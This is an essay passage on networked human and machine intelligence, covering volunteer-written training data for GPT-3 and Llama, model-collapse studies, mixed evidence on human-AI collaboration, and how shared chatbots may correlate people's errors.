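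Networked humanity did help to build these machines. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model from which the first ChatGPT descended, lists the model's training data. English Wikipedia supplied about 0.6 percent of the text OpenAI had collected but about 3 percent of what the model was trained on, because OpenAI repeated it more than three times and used less than half of its general web text. Another 22 percent came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Volunteers had therefore written or picked out about a quarter of the text the model was trained on. In 2023 Meta reported that Wikipedia made up 4.5 percent of the training data for its first Llama model, and Stack Overflow and its sister sites another 2 percent. Companies have since disclosed much less about their data.

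It is hard to say how much worse the models would be without this material, because much of the same knowledge is in books and elsewhere on the web. Companies evidently still value it, since in January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers of its paid service for heavy users of its data. Training models on the volunteers' work is a clear example of Bostrom's point that one form of superintelligence could lead to another, although the volunteers were trying to write an encyclopedia and mostly did not know they were helping to train models.

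The dependence also gives AI companies a reason to want people to keep writing Wikipedia. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained each new model on the previous one's output, the text degenerated into nonsense over several generations. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this largely doesn't happen if developers keep the original human text in the training data alongside the generated text. The danger is therefore manageable as long as someone can still tell the human text from the generated text.

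The evidence on how well people and machines work together is mixed. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to hurt performance on decision tasks and improve it on creative ones. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop ideas for new products. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it, and pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an idea in the top tenth.

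If everyone in a network consults the same model, the network may gain less than its members do. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but the stories were also more alike. The formula for averages shows how this similarity could cancel out the benefit. Suppose a chatbot halves each person's typical error from 10 to 5 but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.8. The typical error of a very large group's average still can't fall below about 4.47 (the square root of 25 × 0.8), the same limit as before.

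Researchers have begun to ask whether groups of AI agents have a collective intelligence of their own. *Superminds Test* (2026) borrows its approach from Woolley and her colleagues, and argues for testing this by giving an agent society structured tasks at several levels of difficulty, because observing how much the agents talk to one another is not enough. The same caution would have been useful in the 1990s, when people who wondered whether the internet was about to think were impressed by the volume of messages on it.

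Vinge hoped that people would supply the goals while machines supplied the power, and this is still possible in a mixed group. But Vaccaro and her colleagues found that adding people usually lowered performance when the AI was already better than they were. As machines improve at more kinds of work, a company that keeps people in its decisions for safety will more often get worse results, and its competitors may decide to leave people out.
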